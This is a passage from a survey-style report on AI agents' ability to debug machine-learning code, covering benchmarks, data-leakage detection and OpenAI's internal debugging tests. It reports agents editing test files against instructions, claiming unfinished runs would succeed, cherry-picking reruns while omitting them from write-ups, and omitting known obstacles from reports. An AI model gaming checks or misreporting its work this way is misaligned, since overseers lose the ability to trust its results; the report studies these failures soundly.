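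Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, published about 10,000 run logs from an earlier attempt at automated research. It found that Anthropic's Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours trying variations of the same few settings. Such persistence is of little use if the fault lies elsewhere. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 20 language-model research tasks, reports failures including impatience, poor use of computing resources and reliance on stock patterns of reasoning.

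Agents also skipped verification or interfered with it. On ML-Dev-Bench, the ReAct agent with Sonnet sometimes handed back a task while training was still running, saying that the run should reach the required performance. The OpenHands agent with Gemini often edited the test files in debugging tasks, against explicit instructions. An edited test can pass while the fault remains in the program, and only a grader with its own copy of the test would detect this.

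Padigela and colleagues also describe an agent breaking its own data pipeline. One task was to download a set of images, find the file of labels and load a version in which half the labels are deliberately noisy. The ReAct agent with Sonnet did this correctly when it was the whole task, but got it wrong when it came at the start of a longer training job. The agent clearly could do the step, so it probably focused less on the data once it had a model to train.

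### Scores and failures in 2026

Agents have improved a lot since those first tests, at least on tasks where they can measure progress. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve the optimizer, one part of the training recipe, without human help. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record in a run of almost nine days. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

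Agents do worse when the job is broader. *PostTrainBench* gives an agent ten hours on one powerful GPU to post-train a model, which means training a raw text predictor further to make it a useful assistant. The best agent's models averaged 27.9%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. On the narrow skill of calling software functions correctly, however, an agent's version of a small Google model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the official version.

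Meta's research group FAIR and four universities released a wider test, Mini-Frontier-Lab, on 6 December 2026. Its 29 tasks range from training a model from random weights to serving a finished assistant. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent, Fable 5.2, reached the expert standard in 3.4% of its attempts. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher speedrun score, because the speedrun gives credit for partial progress on a single problem, while Mini-Frontier-Lab's figure counts only attempts that match an expert.

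The recent test most informative about debugging is InnovationEval, by the research organization Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to invent a post-training method that beat SDPO, a strong method from a recent paper. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

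Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's gained 35% as much as SDPO on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and for equal training time the gain was 15%. Sol's improvement seems to have come from earlier methods it already had access to.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. The best of several runs will usually beat a single run of the old method by chance, even if the new method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. This matters for debugging because comparing repeated runs is a standard way to check whether a repair worked, and the comparison is invalid if the agent keeps only the best run. A later section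 covers cheating on evaluations in general.

Epoch AI also tried newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. These models did not match the paper's result either, which suggests that inventing the method was not the only difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

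Fable 5.1's decision was a question of diagnosis. When a method that has worked for its inventors fails in a new program, either the method does not suit the new setting or the program has a bug. In a first attempt, a bug may well be the more likely explanation. The agent can't tell which explanation is right from a few disappointing scores, however carefully it measures them. It could have checked its version piece by piece against the published description, or tried it on a small problem with a known answer.

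### How far skill at building carries over

A high score on these benchmarks shows that an agent can write code and keep changing it until a number improves. That process includes a lot of debugging, but under conditions that make debugging easier.

AIDE searches through many candidate programs and keeps the best, so when one candidate has a bug, the agent can move on to another without learning what was wrong. This is a sensible way to win a medal, but it is much less useful to a company whose 100,000-line training program has begun to produce slightly worse models, because the company needs that program and can't quickly replace it.

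An agent also doesn't have to work out what its own code is for, at least while the reasoning that produced it is still in context, so it avoids the main difficulty of unfamiliar code.

These results also depend heavily on having a score. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when they counted a competition as a success if any of eight attempts earned a medal. MLE-bench uses a grader to identify the successful attempt, but there is no grader for a silent bug. An agent might produce eight explanations of a slightly high loss, one of them correct, and have no way to tell which.

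Even an agent that can see its score can miss a fault that affects everything it measures. Suppose an agent had been improving a training recipe in the summer of 2024, using a library with the gradient-accumulation error. Each new version and the old one it was compared with would both have contained the bug, so the comparison would not have revealed it. The agent could have found real improvements for weeks, and set a record, without noticing the bug.

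A good counterargument is that long builds require constant debugging. Chan and colleagues count debugging poorly performing models among the skills that MLE-bench tests. Fable 5 could hardly have kept making progress on the speedrun for days without being able to find its own mistakes. In a run that long, an agent's early code may also drop out of its context, so the agent has to reread it much as a newcomer would. Agents on the speedrun also have to work with other people's code, because the task starts from an existing recipe.

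ML-Dev-Bench gives this argument some support. On its 23 tasks other than debugging, the two agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 10 and 11, and the other three solved three or four. The Sonnet agents also did best at debugging, where they each solved four of the seven tasks and the others solved one or two. The comparison covers only five agents and three models, but the two skills are probably related.

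Diagnosing bugs also takes research judgment, which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures separately from coding. The model under test designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a second agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Across eight research problems, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human expert to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Locating a bug requires the same skill of choosing an experiment that uses little compute and separates two explanations. But because the second agent handles errors in the code, the result does not show how well Opus 5.5 would find a bug by reading and running someone else's program.

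Success in long builds is therefore convincing evidence that an agent can handle faults that crash a program or visibly lower a score, since an agent that builds for days must deal with many of them. It is much weaker evidence for faults that leave the monitored score looking normal, because nobody asks the agent to look for them and leaving them in does not visibly hurt its results. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which is based on problems that delayed OpenAI's own research, tests diagnosis of existing projects more directly.

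## Faults in data code, from crashes to silent leakage, 2025 to 2026

Islam and colleagues found more bugs in data preparation than in any other stage of machine-learning work. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether a language model can find or repair the fault in a short data program, so they measure debugging more directly than model-building benchmarks do. But one contains only programs that crash, and the other grades repairs with ready-made tests. Most of the evidence on silent faults in data code comes from separate work on data leakage.

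### DSDBench: where an error starts and where it appears

*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSDBench, which contains 1,117 faulty Python programs. The programs average 65 lines and do jobs such as analysing a table or drawing a chart.

The bugs came from two language models. GPT-4o received working programs, picked out the lines that call data libraries such as pandas, and rewrote those lines with plausible mistakes meant to crash the program. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, wrote programs from scratch and made its own mistakes. The researchers ran all the programs with a tracing tool, discarded those that finished without an error, and recorded two lines for each of the rest. The cause line contains the mistake, and the effect line is where Python stops. For example, if a program turns a column of prices into text on line 12 and crashes on line 40 when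 it tries to average them, the stack trace points to line 40 even though line 12 needs the repair.

The two lines differ in 356 of the 741 programs with a single bug. Each of the 376 programs with multiple bugs combines two to nine of the single bugs from the same task.

The model under test received the task and the code, and had to name both lines exactly and predict the error message. It could not run the program or open the data files.

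| Model | Cause line, one bug | Cause line, several bugs | Effect line, one bug | Effect line, several bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3% | 15.1% | 34.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6% | 21.4% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 20.3% | 34.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 0.0% |

All five models found the cause line more often than the effect line. In ordinary debugging the effect line is easy to find because the stack trace prints it, but these models did not run the program and had to work out step by step where it would fail. The effect scores are therefore weak evidence about practical debugging, and the cause scores would probably be higher if the models had seen the stack trace.

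Much of the large drop in scores when code has several bugs may be simple arithmetic. An answer seems to count as correct only if it gets every bug right. A model that finds 39% of single causes would then find both of two about 15% of the time and all of three about 6%, even if the bugs did not interfere with each other. GPT-4o scored 20.3% on the tasks with several bugs.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on programs with several bugs. In a random sample with only 40 such programs, DeepSeek-R1 found the causes in 13 (32.5%) and DeepSeek-V3 in 5 (12.5%).

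Bugs involving pandas, the main library for handling tables, were the hardest. DeepSeek-V3's precision in identifying their causes was 41%, compared with 88% for bugs involving scikit-learn, a library of standard machine-learning methods. One likely reason is that many pandas mistakes, such as asking for a column that does not exist, can be found only by looking at the data. Yang, Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the very low scores on missing files.

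### MLDebugging: repairs across 126 libraries

*MLDebugging* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,175 faulty programs that draw on 126 Python libraries, with two to six in each program. The "ML" stands for "multi-library". GPT-4o produced 609 of the programs by failing at tasks from BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and the researchers created the other 566 by injecting bugs to balance the bug types. The model under test gets the faulty program and a description of what it should do, and returns a corrected version. The repair counts if it passes every test case.

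| Bug type | Where the mistake lies | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | Passing data between libraries | 60.0% | 55.3% |
| Data transfer issue | Passing data between libraries | 52.8% | 49.1% |
| Function parameter error | Calling a library function | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Parameter configuration error | Calling a library function | 76.3% | 70.4% |
| Function misuse | Calling a library function | 56.2% | 53.0% |
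| Requirement misunderstanding | Understanding the task | 23.8% | 21.0% |
| Import error | Loading the right libraries | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| All | | 58.7% | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 did best of the 20 models. The weakest, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, repaired 20.6%. Reasoning did not help here, although it did on DSDBench. QwQ, a reasoning model, repaired 46.5%, while the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 model of about the same size repaired 55.7%.

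The low score on misunderstood requirements is the most relevant to silent bugs, because a program that performs the wrong task may still run without errors. The model scored low even though it had a description of the intended task. The import score is less reliable, since 34.8% appears to be 8 of 23 programs.

A repair that passes the tests is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model found the bug. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) injects bugs into programs from BigCodeBench and checks which lines a model changes. Models tended to edit more than necessary, increasingly so as the number of bugs rose.

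The newest models tested on either benchmark came out around January 2025, almost two years ago, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. Current models would probably score much higher, especially as agents that can run the code.

Even a perfect score on DSDBench would not show that a model can find silent bugs, because the benchmark excludes them at every stage of its construction. It instructs GPT-4o to inject errors that halt the program. It takes only the hard tasks from one of its sources, because bugs injected into the easier ones rarely caused a crash. It then discards every program that ran to the end, probably including some that produced a wrong answer.

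### How data leakage inflates a score

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches training. Unlike most silent bugs, it makes the result look better, so developers are less likely to look for a bug than they would be after a disappointing score.

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates leakage with a program of about a dozen lines. The program creates 200 rows of data, each with 10,000 random numbers as features, and labels every row 0 or 1 at random. The features have no real relationship to the labels, so a valid test should give an accuracy of about 50%. But the program picks the 25 features most closely related to the labels before splitting the rows into 150 for training and 50 for testing. It reports an accuracy of 76%, or 38 of the 50 test rows.

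The mistake is choosing the features before splitting the data. Over 200 rows, a random feature typically has a correlation of about 0.07 (1/√200) with random labels. But with 10,000 features, the best 25 will have correlations stronger than about 0.21 by chance. These chance correlations hold over all 200 rows, including those later used for testing, so a pattern learned from the training rows also works on the test rows. Each feature predicts the labels only weakly, but by a rough calculation, adding the 25 together with the right signs would label almost 90% of the rows correctly.

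A significance test would not expose the fault. Random guessing would get 38 or more of 50 right only about once in 6,500 attempts, so the result looks very convincing. Splitting the data first and choosing the features using only the 150 training rows fixes the fault. The chosen features are then useless on the test rows, and accuracy returns to about 50%.

This example is extreme because it has 50 times as many features as rows. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) reports typical effects across 2,047 datasets, measured in AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Rescaling the data before splitting it, the standard textbook example of leakage, added at most 0.005. Repeatedly checking the test score and keeping the best result added 0.040. A checker that treats all leaks as equally serious will therefore produce many warnings that hardly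 matter.

Leakage is common in published research. By mid-2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had collected reports of it in 648 papers across 30 scientific fields, according to Roth. Their 2023 count was 329 papers in 17 fields (cited in *scicode-lint*, Samsonau, 2026). These counts cover only known cases, so they don't give the share of all papers with leakage. In public code, an automatic checker built by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues raised at least one leakage warning for 29.6% of 107,603 GitHub notebooks (documents that mix code and results). Even among tutorials, the figure was 16.2%.

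### What static analysis catches

That checker uses static analysis, which means it examines the code without running it. It follows each dataset through the program and labels the operations along the way. Operations that treat each row separately, such as replacing missing values with a fixed number, are safe. Operations that combine rows, such as taking an average, can carry information from one row to another. The tool then works out which data trained each model and which data evaluated it, and looks for three patterns:

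- *Overlap leakage*: the training and test data share rows, or rows derived from the same originals. This happens when a program creates extra examples by blending existing ones and splits the data afterwards.
- *Preprocessing leakage*: the training data depends on something computed partly from the test data, as in the feature-selection example.
- *Multi-test leakage*: the program evaluates on the same data repeatedly, and has no untouched test data left for a final check.

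The researchers labelled 100 notebooks by hand, and the tool could analyse 94 of them. It made three yes-or-no decisions per notebook and got 262 of 282 right, an accuracy of 92.9%. But only 59 of the 282 were real leaks, so a tool that never reported a leak would have scored 79%. Of the tool's 41 reports, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 leaks. Some of the misses involved libraries it did not support or models that the program had saved to disk and reloaded.

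People find this difficult too. A comparison with the tool's output showed that 7 of one researcher's 100 initial labels for the notebooks were wrong. In the GitHub notebooks with preprocessing leakage, the leaking operation was on average 293 lines away from where the program used the training data.

The tool does not detect two kinds of leakage, which Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues leave out because detecting them requires understanding the data. One is a column that gives away the answer, such as the date of death in a hospital dataset, which would reveal which patients survived. The other is a random split of data recorded over time, which puts later events in the training set. The tool also can't detect that someone used the same test set in an earlier version of the notebook. Later work has mostly made such checks easier to use. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025), for example, finds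 the same three types of leakage inside a popular code editor and can rewrite the notebook to remove them.

A language model could in principle do better on the first two, because it can interpret column names such as "date of death".

### How MLE-STAR checks its own code

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for Kaggle competitions that uses a language model to check its scripts for data leakage. Before running each script it writes, the agent extracts the part that prepares the data and has the model look for leakage there. If the model finds a problem, it writes a corrected version, which the agent puts back into the script. Checking only the data preparation saves effort on long scripts but would miss a leak elsewhere.

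In one example, a script joined the training and test tables and filled in missing ages with the median of the combined data. The checker's version computes the statistics on the training data alone and applies them to the test data.

The researchers also give an example without the checker, from a competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship vanished. As the agent refined its script, its accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868 on its own validation data but fell from 0.803 to 0.734 on the test data. The agent had built features from the answer column, which the test data does not contain. Because it chose between versions by validation accuracy, the leak led it to prefer a worse model.

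This is good evidence that such a check is worth having, but it doesn't show how well the check works, because it covers one competition and the main results include neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm count. The agent had also written the code itself.

Other agents have the same problem. *SemPipes* (2026) gives examples of leakage in code written by AIDE, the harness that did best in the first MLE-bench results, and compares them to common mistakes on Kaggle. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues had found preprocessing leakage in more than 55% of the notebooks they checked from two Kaggle competitions. Language models have probably learned from a lot of code like this.

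### Language models checking other people's data code

Few studies have measured how well language models find silent faults in data code they did not write. The most direct tests of leakage used an old model and a small one.

In *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, Alturayeif and Hassine (2025) gave a GPT model a definition of leakage and asked it whether short pieces of code from Kaggle contained a leak. About 25 of the 381 pieces in the test set did. With no examples in the prompt, the model found 38% of the leaks, but only 6% of the pieces it flagged contained one. It flagged roughly 160 pieces to catch nine or ten leaks, about as many as it would have caught by flagging the same number at random. With three examples of each kind in the prompt, it found 52% of the leaks, and 19% of the pieces it flagged contained one. CodeBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on labelled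 examples, found 64% of the leaks, and 83% of the pieces it flagged contained one.

The task was difficult partly because an isolated piece of code may not show whether the program has already split the data, which often determines whether a rescaling step leaks. The result is a poor guide to current models, which are far stronger than the GPT-4 generation and can read the whole program.

Samsonau's tool, scicode-lint, uses a small model with 8 billion weights to read each whole file and answer 66 narrow questions, such as whether the program computes averages over data that includes test rows. Claude Opus 4.6 helped design the questions. Samsonau tested the tool on the notebooks that Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues had labelled. The tool found every case of preprocessing leakage, and 65% of its alarms for that type were correct. It found only 18% of the multi-test leakage cases and none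 of the overlap leakage cases.

The tool was 97.7% accurate on its own test files but did worse on code from published papers. Samsonau had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the tool's alarms on code from 38 papers, and it accepted 62% of the alarms. It accepted only 5 of 21 in the most serious category, which includes data leakage and forgetting to reset the gradients. Short test files with one obvious mistake are evidently much easier to check than real research code.

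The closest thing to a test on broken pipelines in general is *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), in which language models check the reference programs that other benchmarks use as answer keys. One task asked for the correlation between the length of genes and their average activity. The reference program first dropped some genes with a filter that was not in the instructions, so a correct answer could be marked wrong. Experts had identified 24 problems in 17 tasks. The best single model, Opus 4.6, found the root cause of 13, and five models together found 20. The models could compare each program with written instructions, which a programmer who inherits a data pipeline often doesn't have.

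Language models detect flaws much more accurately when they have access to the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model audit research done by automated systems for four kinds of flaw, including leakage. The model answered a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several models recognized leakage from the text of a paper on gesture recognition, but this was a single case, and the researchers had already found the flaw.

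The most recent evidence concerns experiment plans. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took 1,858 experiments from published papers and added one flaw to a copy of each. Only about 50 of the flaws are leaks. Anthropic's Opus 5 saw each pair in both orders and picked the sound version both times in 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. When it rated each version separately, it rated the sound one higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The second figure is more relevant to debugging, because a programmer with a leaky pipeline doesn't have a clean copy to compare it with.

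Some errors were failures of judgment, as when one model noticed a leak but preferred the flawed plan because it disclosed the leak. On a harder subset, two older models did better when the researchers told them that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw, but someone checking a pipeline that appears to work has neither hint.

There is even less evidence on other silent faults in data code. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of whether models can find where someone else's pipeline joins the wrong rows of two tables, shifts labels by one row, or preprocesses data differently in training and in use. ML-Dev-Bench's normalization task covers one case of inconsistent preprocessing.

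Research on silent data errors has mostly examined agents' own work. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests pipelines that 11 models wrote. *Fail Loudly* (2026) reports that DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that checks its work as it goes, still gave wrong answers without warning on 405 of 1,054 tasks. A new system, RADAR, reduced this to 289, partly by gathering better evidence before acting. For example, an agent can list every value in a column before selecting rows by a value such as a country name, because the first few rows can't show that a value is missing from the rest.

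## OpenAI's test on its own research delays, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI tests its models on problems that delayed its own research. It calls the test OpenAI-Proof Q&A because each problem took a team at the company more than a day to solve. OpenAI publishes the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it releases with new models.

The test is part of OpenAI's effort to judge how much a model could speed up AI research, a risk it calls AI self-improvement. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "High" level for this risk if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. Much of such an engineer's job is finding out why an experiment went wrong, so OpenAI tests debugging alongside coding and model-building.

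### What the model receives and what it must explain

The test has 20 problems, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs and launches. The problems include unexpected drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle mistakes in code.

For each problem, the model works in a container (an isolated computing environment) with access to code and records of past runs, such as logs and experiment data. It must find and explain the root cause. The score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, so a model that is right once in several attempts gets credit only for that one attempt.

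The test mainly covers two of the six steps of diagnosis: localizing the problem and explaining it. Someone at OpenAI had already noticed each problem, and the model doesn't have to make or verify a repair.

This test is still much closer to diagnosing unfamiliar code than building a model from scratch is. The model didn't write the code, can't replace it with a new program as an agent in a Kaggle competition can, and has no score to improve by trial and error. Many of the symptoms are also typical of silent bugs.

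These problems come from internal projects, so models are also less likely to have memorized the answers than they were for the Stack Overflow faults that GPT-4 identified so well.

### The scores

| Model | Released | Score | Equivalent in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Level with GPT-5.2-Codex | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 8.33% | 1.7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early 2026 | 5.8% | 1.2 of 20 |
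| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | No higher than 8.33% | At most 1.7 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | No higher than 5.8% | At most 1.2 of 20 |

Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 had the top score when it was released. Codex models, which are versions OpenAI tuned for programming as agents, scored higher both times. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.2-Codex scored highest, at 8.33%. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI compared three models, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 5.8%.

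These models improved on other work over the same months. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model on ten PaperBench papers but only matched its predecessor on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did significantly better than earlier models on 30 MLE-bench competitions, and that GPT-5.5 did better still.

OpenAI's cards also include Monorepo-Bench, which tests whether an agent can make changes to the company's own code. The agent gets a large internal repository as it stood before a past change, along with a written description of what to change, and hidden tests check the result. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each did slightly better than the models OpenAI compared them with. As in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the agent has to find its way around code it didn't write, but it doesn't have to discover what is wrong because it is told what the finished change should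 do.

There is only weak evidence that models' skill at building was improving faster than their skill at diagnosis. The test was small and the scores were low, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in diagnosis.

### How much 20 problems can show

Each problem counts for five percentage points, so a model that tried each problem once could not score 8.33%, as GPT-5.2-Codex did, or 5.8%, as GPT-5.3-Codex did. These scores must be averages over repeated attempts. If every problem got the same number of attempts, 8.33% requires at least three per problem (5 successes in 60 attempts) and 5.8% requires at least six (7 in 120). If both models made six attempts per problem, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 10 times in 120 and GPT-5.3-Codex 7 times, so the apparent decline would be a difference of three successful attempts.

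An average also doesn't show which problems a model can solve. A model with ten successes in 120 attempts could have solved one problem in all six attempts, another in four, and the other 18 in none. Or it could have solved ten problems once each. In the first case, the model would be dependable on a few problems. In the second, it would have some chance on half of the set, but a user would have to sort its rare correct explanations from many wrong ones.

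The uncertainty is large in both cases. If a model tries each of the 20 problems once and solves one, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 0.1% to 25%. If it solves two, the interval is about 1% to 32%. Repeated attempts narrow the range only up to a point, because retrying the same 20 problems reveals little about how the model would do on a new one. With ten successes in 120 attempts, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on whether the successes are spread across many problems or concentrated in a few. The gap between 8.33% and 5.8% is only 2.5 points.

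Reliably telling those two success rates apart would require roughly 1,600 problems for each model, if the models worked on separate sets. Probably no laboratory has recorded that many day-long delays.

These results are therefore very weak evidence of how the models rank, but much stronger evidence that their scores are low. Even the widest interval above has an upper end below one third, so the models up to GPT-5.5 would fail most problems like these on a single attempt.

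### Half marks on a larger set of bugs

GPT-5.5 did far better on another OpenAI test of real debugging, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It measures whether a model can solve 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, with a median of 50.5%, but OpenAI did not find a significant improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking.

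OpenAI gives two reasons for testing how well models debug. Bugs waste computing time and delay experimental results, so a model that debugs well could speed up research dramatically. OpenAI also expects models to improve at debugging before they improve at research in general, because debugging often requires searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure.

The evaluation includes six tasks about alignment auditing, which is checking whether a model behaves as its developers intended. The model being tested has to rediscover misbehaviour, or a badly built training environment, that researchers had found in real experiments. A training environment is a set of simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and a bad one might reward the model for something other than doing the task. The model being tested gets no hint about what to look for, so these tasks test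 whether it can notice a problem, which most debugging benchmarks leave out. The 50.5% doesn't show how GPT-5.5 did on these six tasks.

OpenAI also very roughly estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced researcher, and compared success on short and long tasks. For this comparison, it counted any help that would let the researcher make progress again as a pass, including a partial explanation of the cause or the fix. Even by this generous standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the longer tasks.

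With 41 tasks, the standard error of an average score can be as large as 8 percentage points, so GPT-5.5 could be somewhat better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at this work without the difference being statistically significant. But a score near 50% leaves plenty of room for improvement to show, so the flat result can't be explained by all the tasks being far too hard, as it could be on OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

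### Why the scores were so low

GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on one set of problems from OpenAI's own work and at most 5.8% on another, OpenAI-Proof Q&A. This gap is the best available clue to what OpenAI-Proof Q&A measures. A general inability to debug code from a leading laboratory can't explain it.

The way OpenAI chose the problems partly explains the low scores. Each of the 20 had delayed a team by more than a day, so the set contains none of the ordinary bugs that an engineer fixes within hours. A model could be very helpful with those and still score close to zero on this test. The selection may also be biased against models. If OpenAI's engineers were already using language models when these problems came up, bugs that a model could solve quickly would seldom have caused a long enough delay to be included.

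However, a team delayed by a day could have spent most of it waiting rather than thinking, because a fault like the one in the TTrace paper takes hours of training to show. A model that starts with the logs of a finished run skips that wait, so some of the 20 problems may have been easier for the models than for the people who first solved them.

Grading probably accounts for another part of the gap. OpenAI-Proof Q&A grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. For the 41 bugs, OpenAI introduced a separate pass mark to compare short and long tasks, which suggests that the main score allows partial credit. A model that correctly traces a fall in accuracy to the data loader but gives the wrong reason could still save a researcher hours. Its answer might earn some credit on the 41-bug test, but it would presumably fail on OpenAI-Proof Q&A because it doesn't explain the root cause.

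A strict answer key can also reject correct answers, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found when they compared fault detectors. This is probably less of a problem in OpenAI's test, because a specific mistake in a training program usually has one correct explanation. But a drop in performance can have several contributing causes, and the grader might expect a different cause from the one the model found.

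The effect of missing context is harder to assess. OpenAI's engineers knew things about the code that were not written down and that a newcomer would not know. They could also start new training runs to test an idea, as Daniel and Michael Han did to find the gradient-accumulation error. A model in a container can read records and may be able to run small programs, but it probably can't repeat a training run that used hundreds of GPUs.

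The BLOOM bug shows how much this could matter. A model with the saved weights from each GPU could find in minutes that copies of the same layer no longer matched. If it had only the loss curve, which looked normal, it would have to find the mistake by reading the optimizer's code and would have little reason to look there.

Giving the same containers to good engineers who had not worked on the projects would show how much missing context affects the scores. If they solved 15 of the 20 problems in a day, the low scores would mostly reflect the models' lack of skill, whereas if they solved only two, the scores would mostly reflect information missing from the records. The original team's time can't replace this comparison because the team had knowledge and equipment that the models lacked.

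GPT-5.5's failures seem to come partly from a lack of skill. It became less reliable as the debugging tasks got longer, even when a partial explanation was enough to pass, so strict grading cannot explain the decline. Missing context might explain some of it, if longer problems depend more on what the team knew. Stopping early, as earlier agents often did on MLE-bench and PaperBench, would also lower scores more on long problems.

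OpenAI describes the results of all its capability tests as lower bounds on what its models can do. It tried several ways of prompting and equipping the models, but notes that longer runs, further training or a different harness could bring out abilities that the tests did not. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't do something than a high score is that it can.

Problem selection and strict grading probably explain most of the gap between the two scores, and the remaining weakness is in long investigations. GPT-5.5's 50.5% is the more relevant figure for a researcher with an ordinary bug, while the lower score is more relevant to a fault that a team has already spent a day trying and failing to fix.

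### The High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

Results on OpenAI-Proof Q&A were one of several reasons OpenAI concluded that its models up to GPT-5.5 were below the High level for self-improvement. The three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, did not reach that level either.

In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company, so GPT-6 Astra did not meet the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had introduced that model eleven weeks earlier as the most capable the company had ever broadly deployed.

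The rating makes GPT-5.5's scores a poor guide to how well the best current models debug. Debugging is a large part of a research engineer's work, so a model equivalent to one should be considerably better at it than GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, considers the rating unsurprising and credits OpenAI with admitting it.

But a rating is much coarser than a test score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses a group of evaluations to assess the High level, followed by additional assessments for information. A model can do well enough across such a group and still be weak on one kind of task, as human engineers can. The threshold is also a modest standard for this purpose, because each problem in OpenAI-Proof Q&A had occupied a whole team for more than a day, and a mid-career engineer working alone would probably fail many of them.

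Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the OpenAI summary that Mowshowitz reproduces. This could make their diagnoses harder to rely on, since the report is often the main product of debugging. If an agent blames the data loader but omits that the fault persisted after it replaced the data loader, a researcher reading the report has no reason to doubt the explanation.

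## Silent errors and numerical instability in training and serving code, 2026

OpenAI keeps its debugging problems private, so outsiders cannot see which faults its models miss. In 2026, several research groups published work on public code, where readers can check both the faults and the fixes. Little of this work is about training code. The most detailed experiments are on serving code and on formulas from scientific code, so they provide only indirect evidence about training.

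### How Ekka compares two runs

After training, companies run a model with serving software, which developers optimize heavily for speed. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two of the most popular open-source serving programs.

One of the errors affected Gemma 3, a Google model whose score on a common-sense test fell by nearly 30% in vLLM. Asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model correctly answered $29 in Hugging Face's slower Transformers library but answered $100 in vLLM. Nothing crashed, and the developers spent months on wrong explanations. The fault was in the attention code, which lets the network use information from earlier tokens. Some layers of Gemma 3 should use only a window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer.

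Developers often investigate such errors by comparing the suspect program with one they trust, as they did for about half of the 70 resolved errors that Gu and colleagues surveyed. The comparison is laborious because fast serving software divides the network into different parts and stores the numbers in a different order. Ekka uses a language model to make the comparison.

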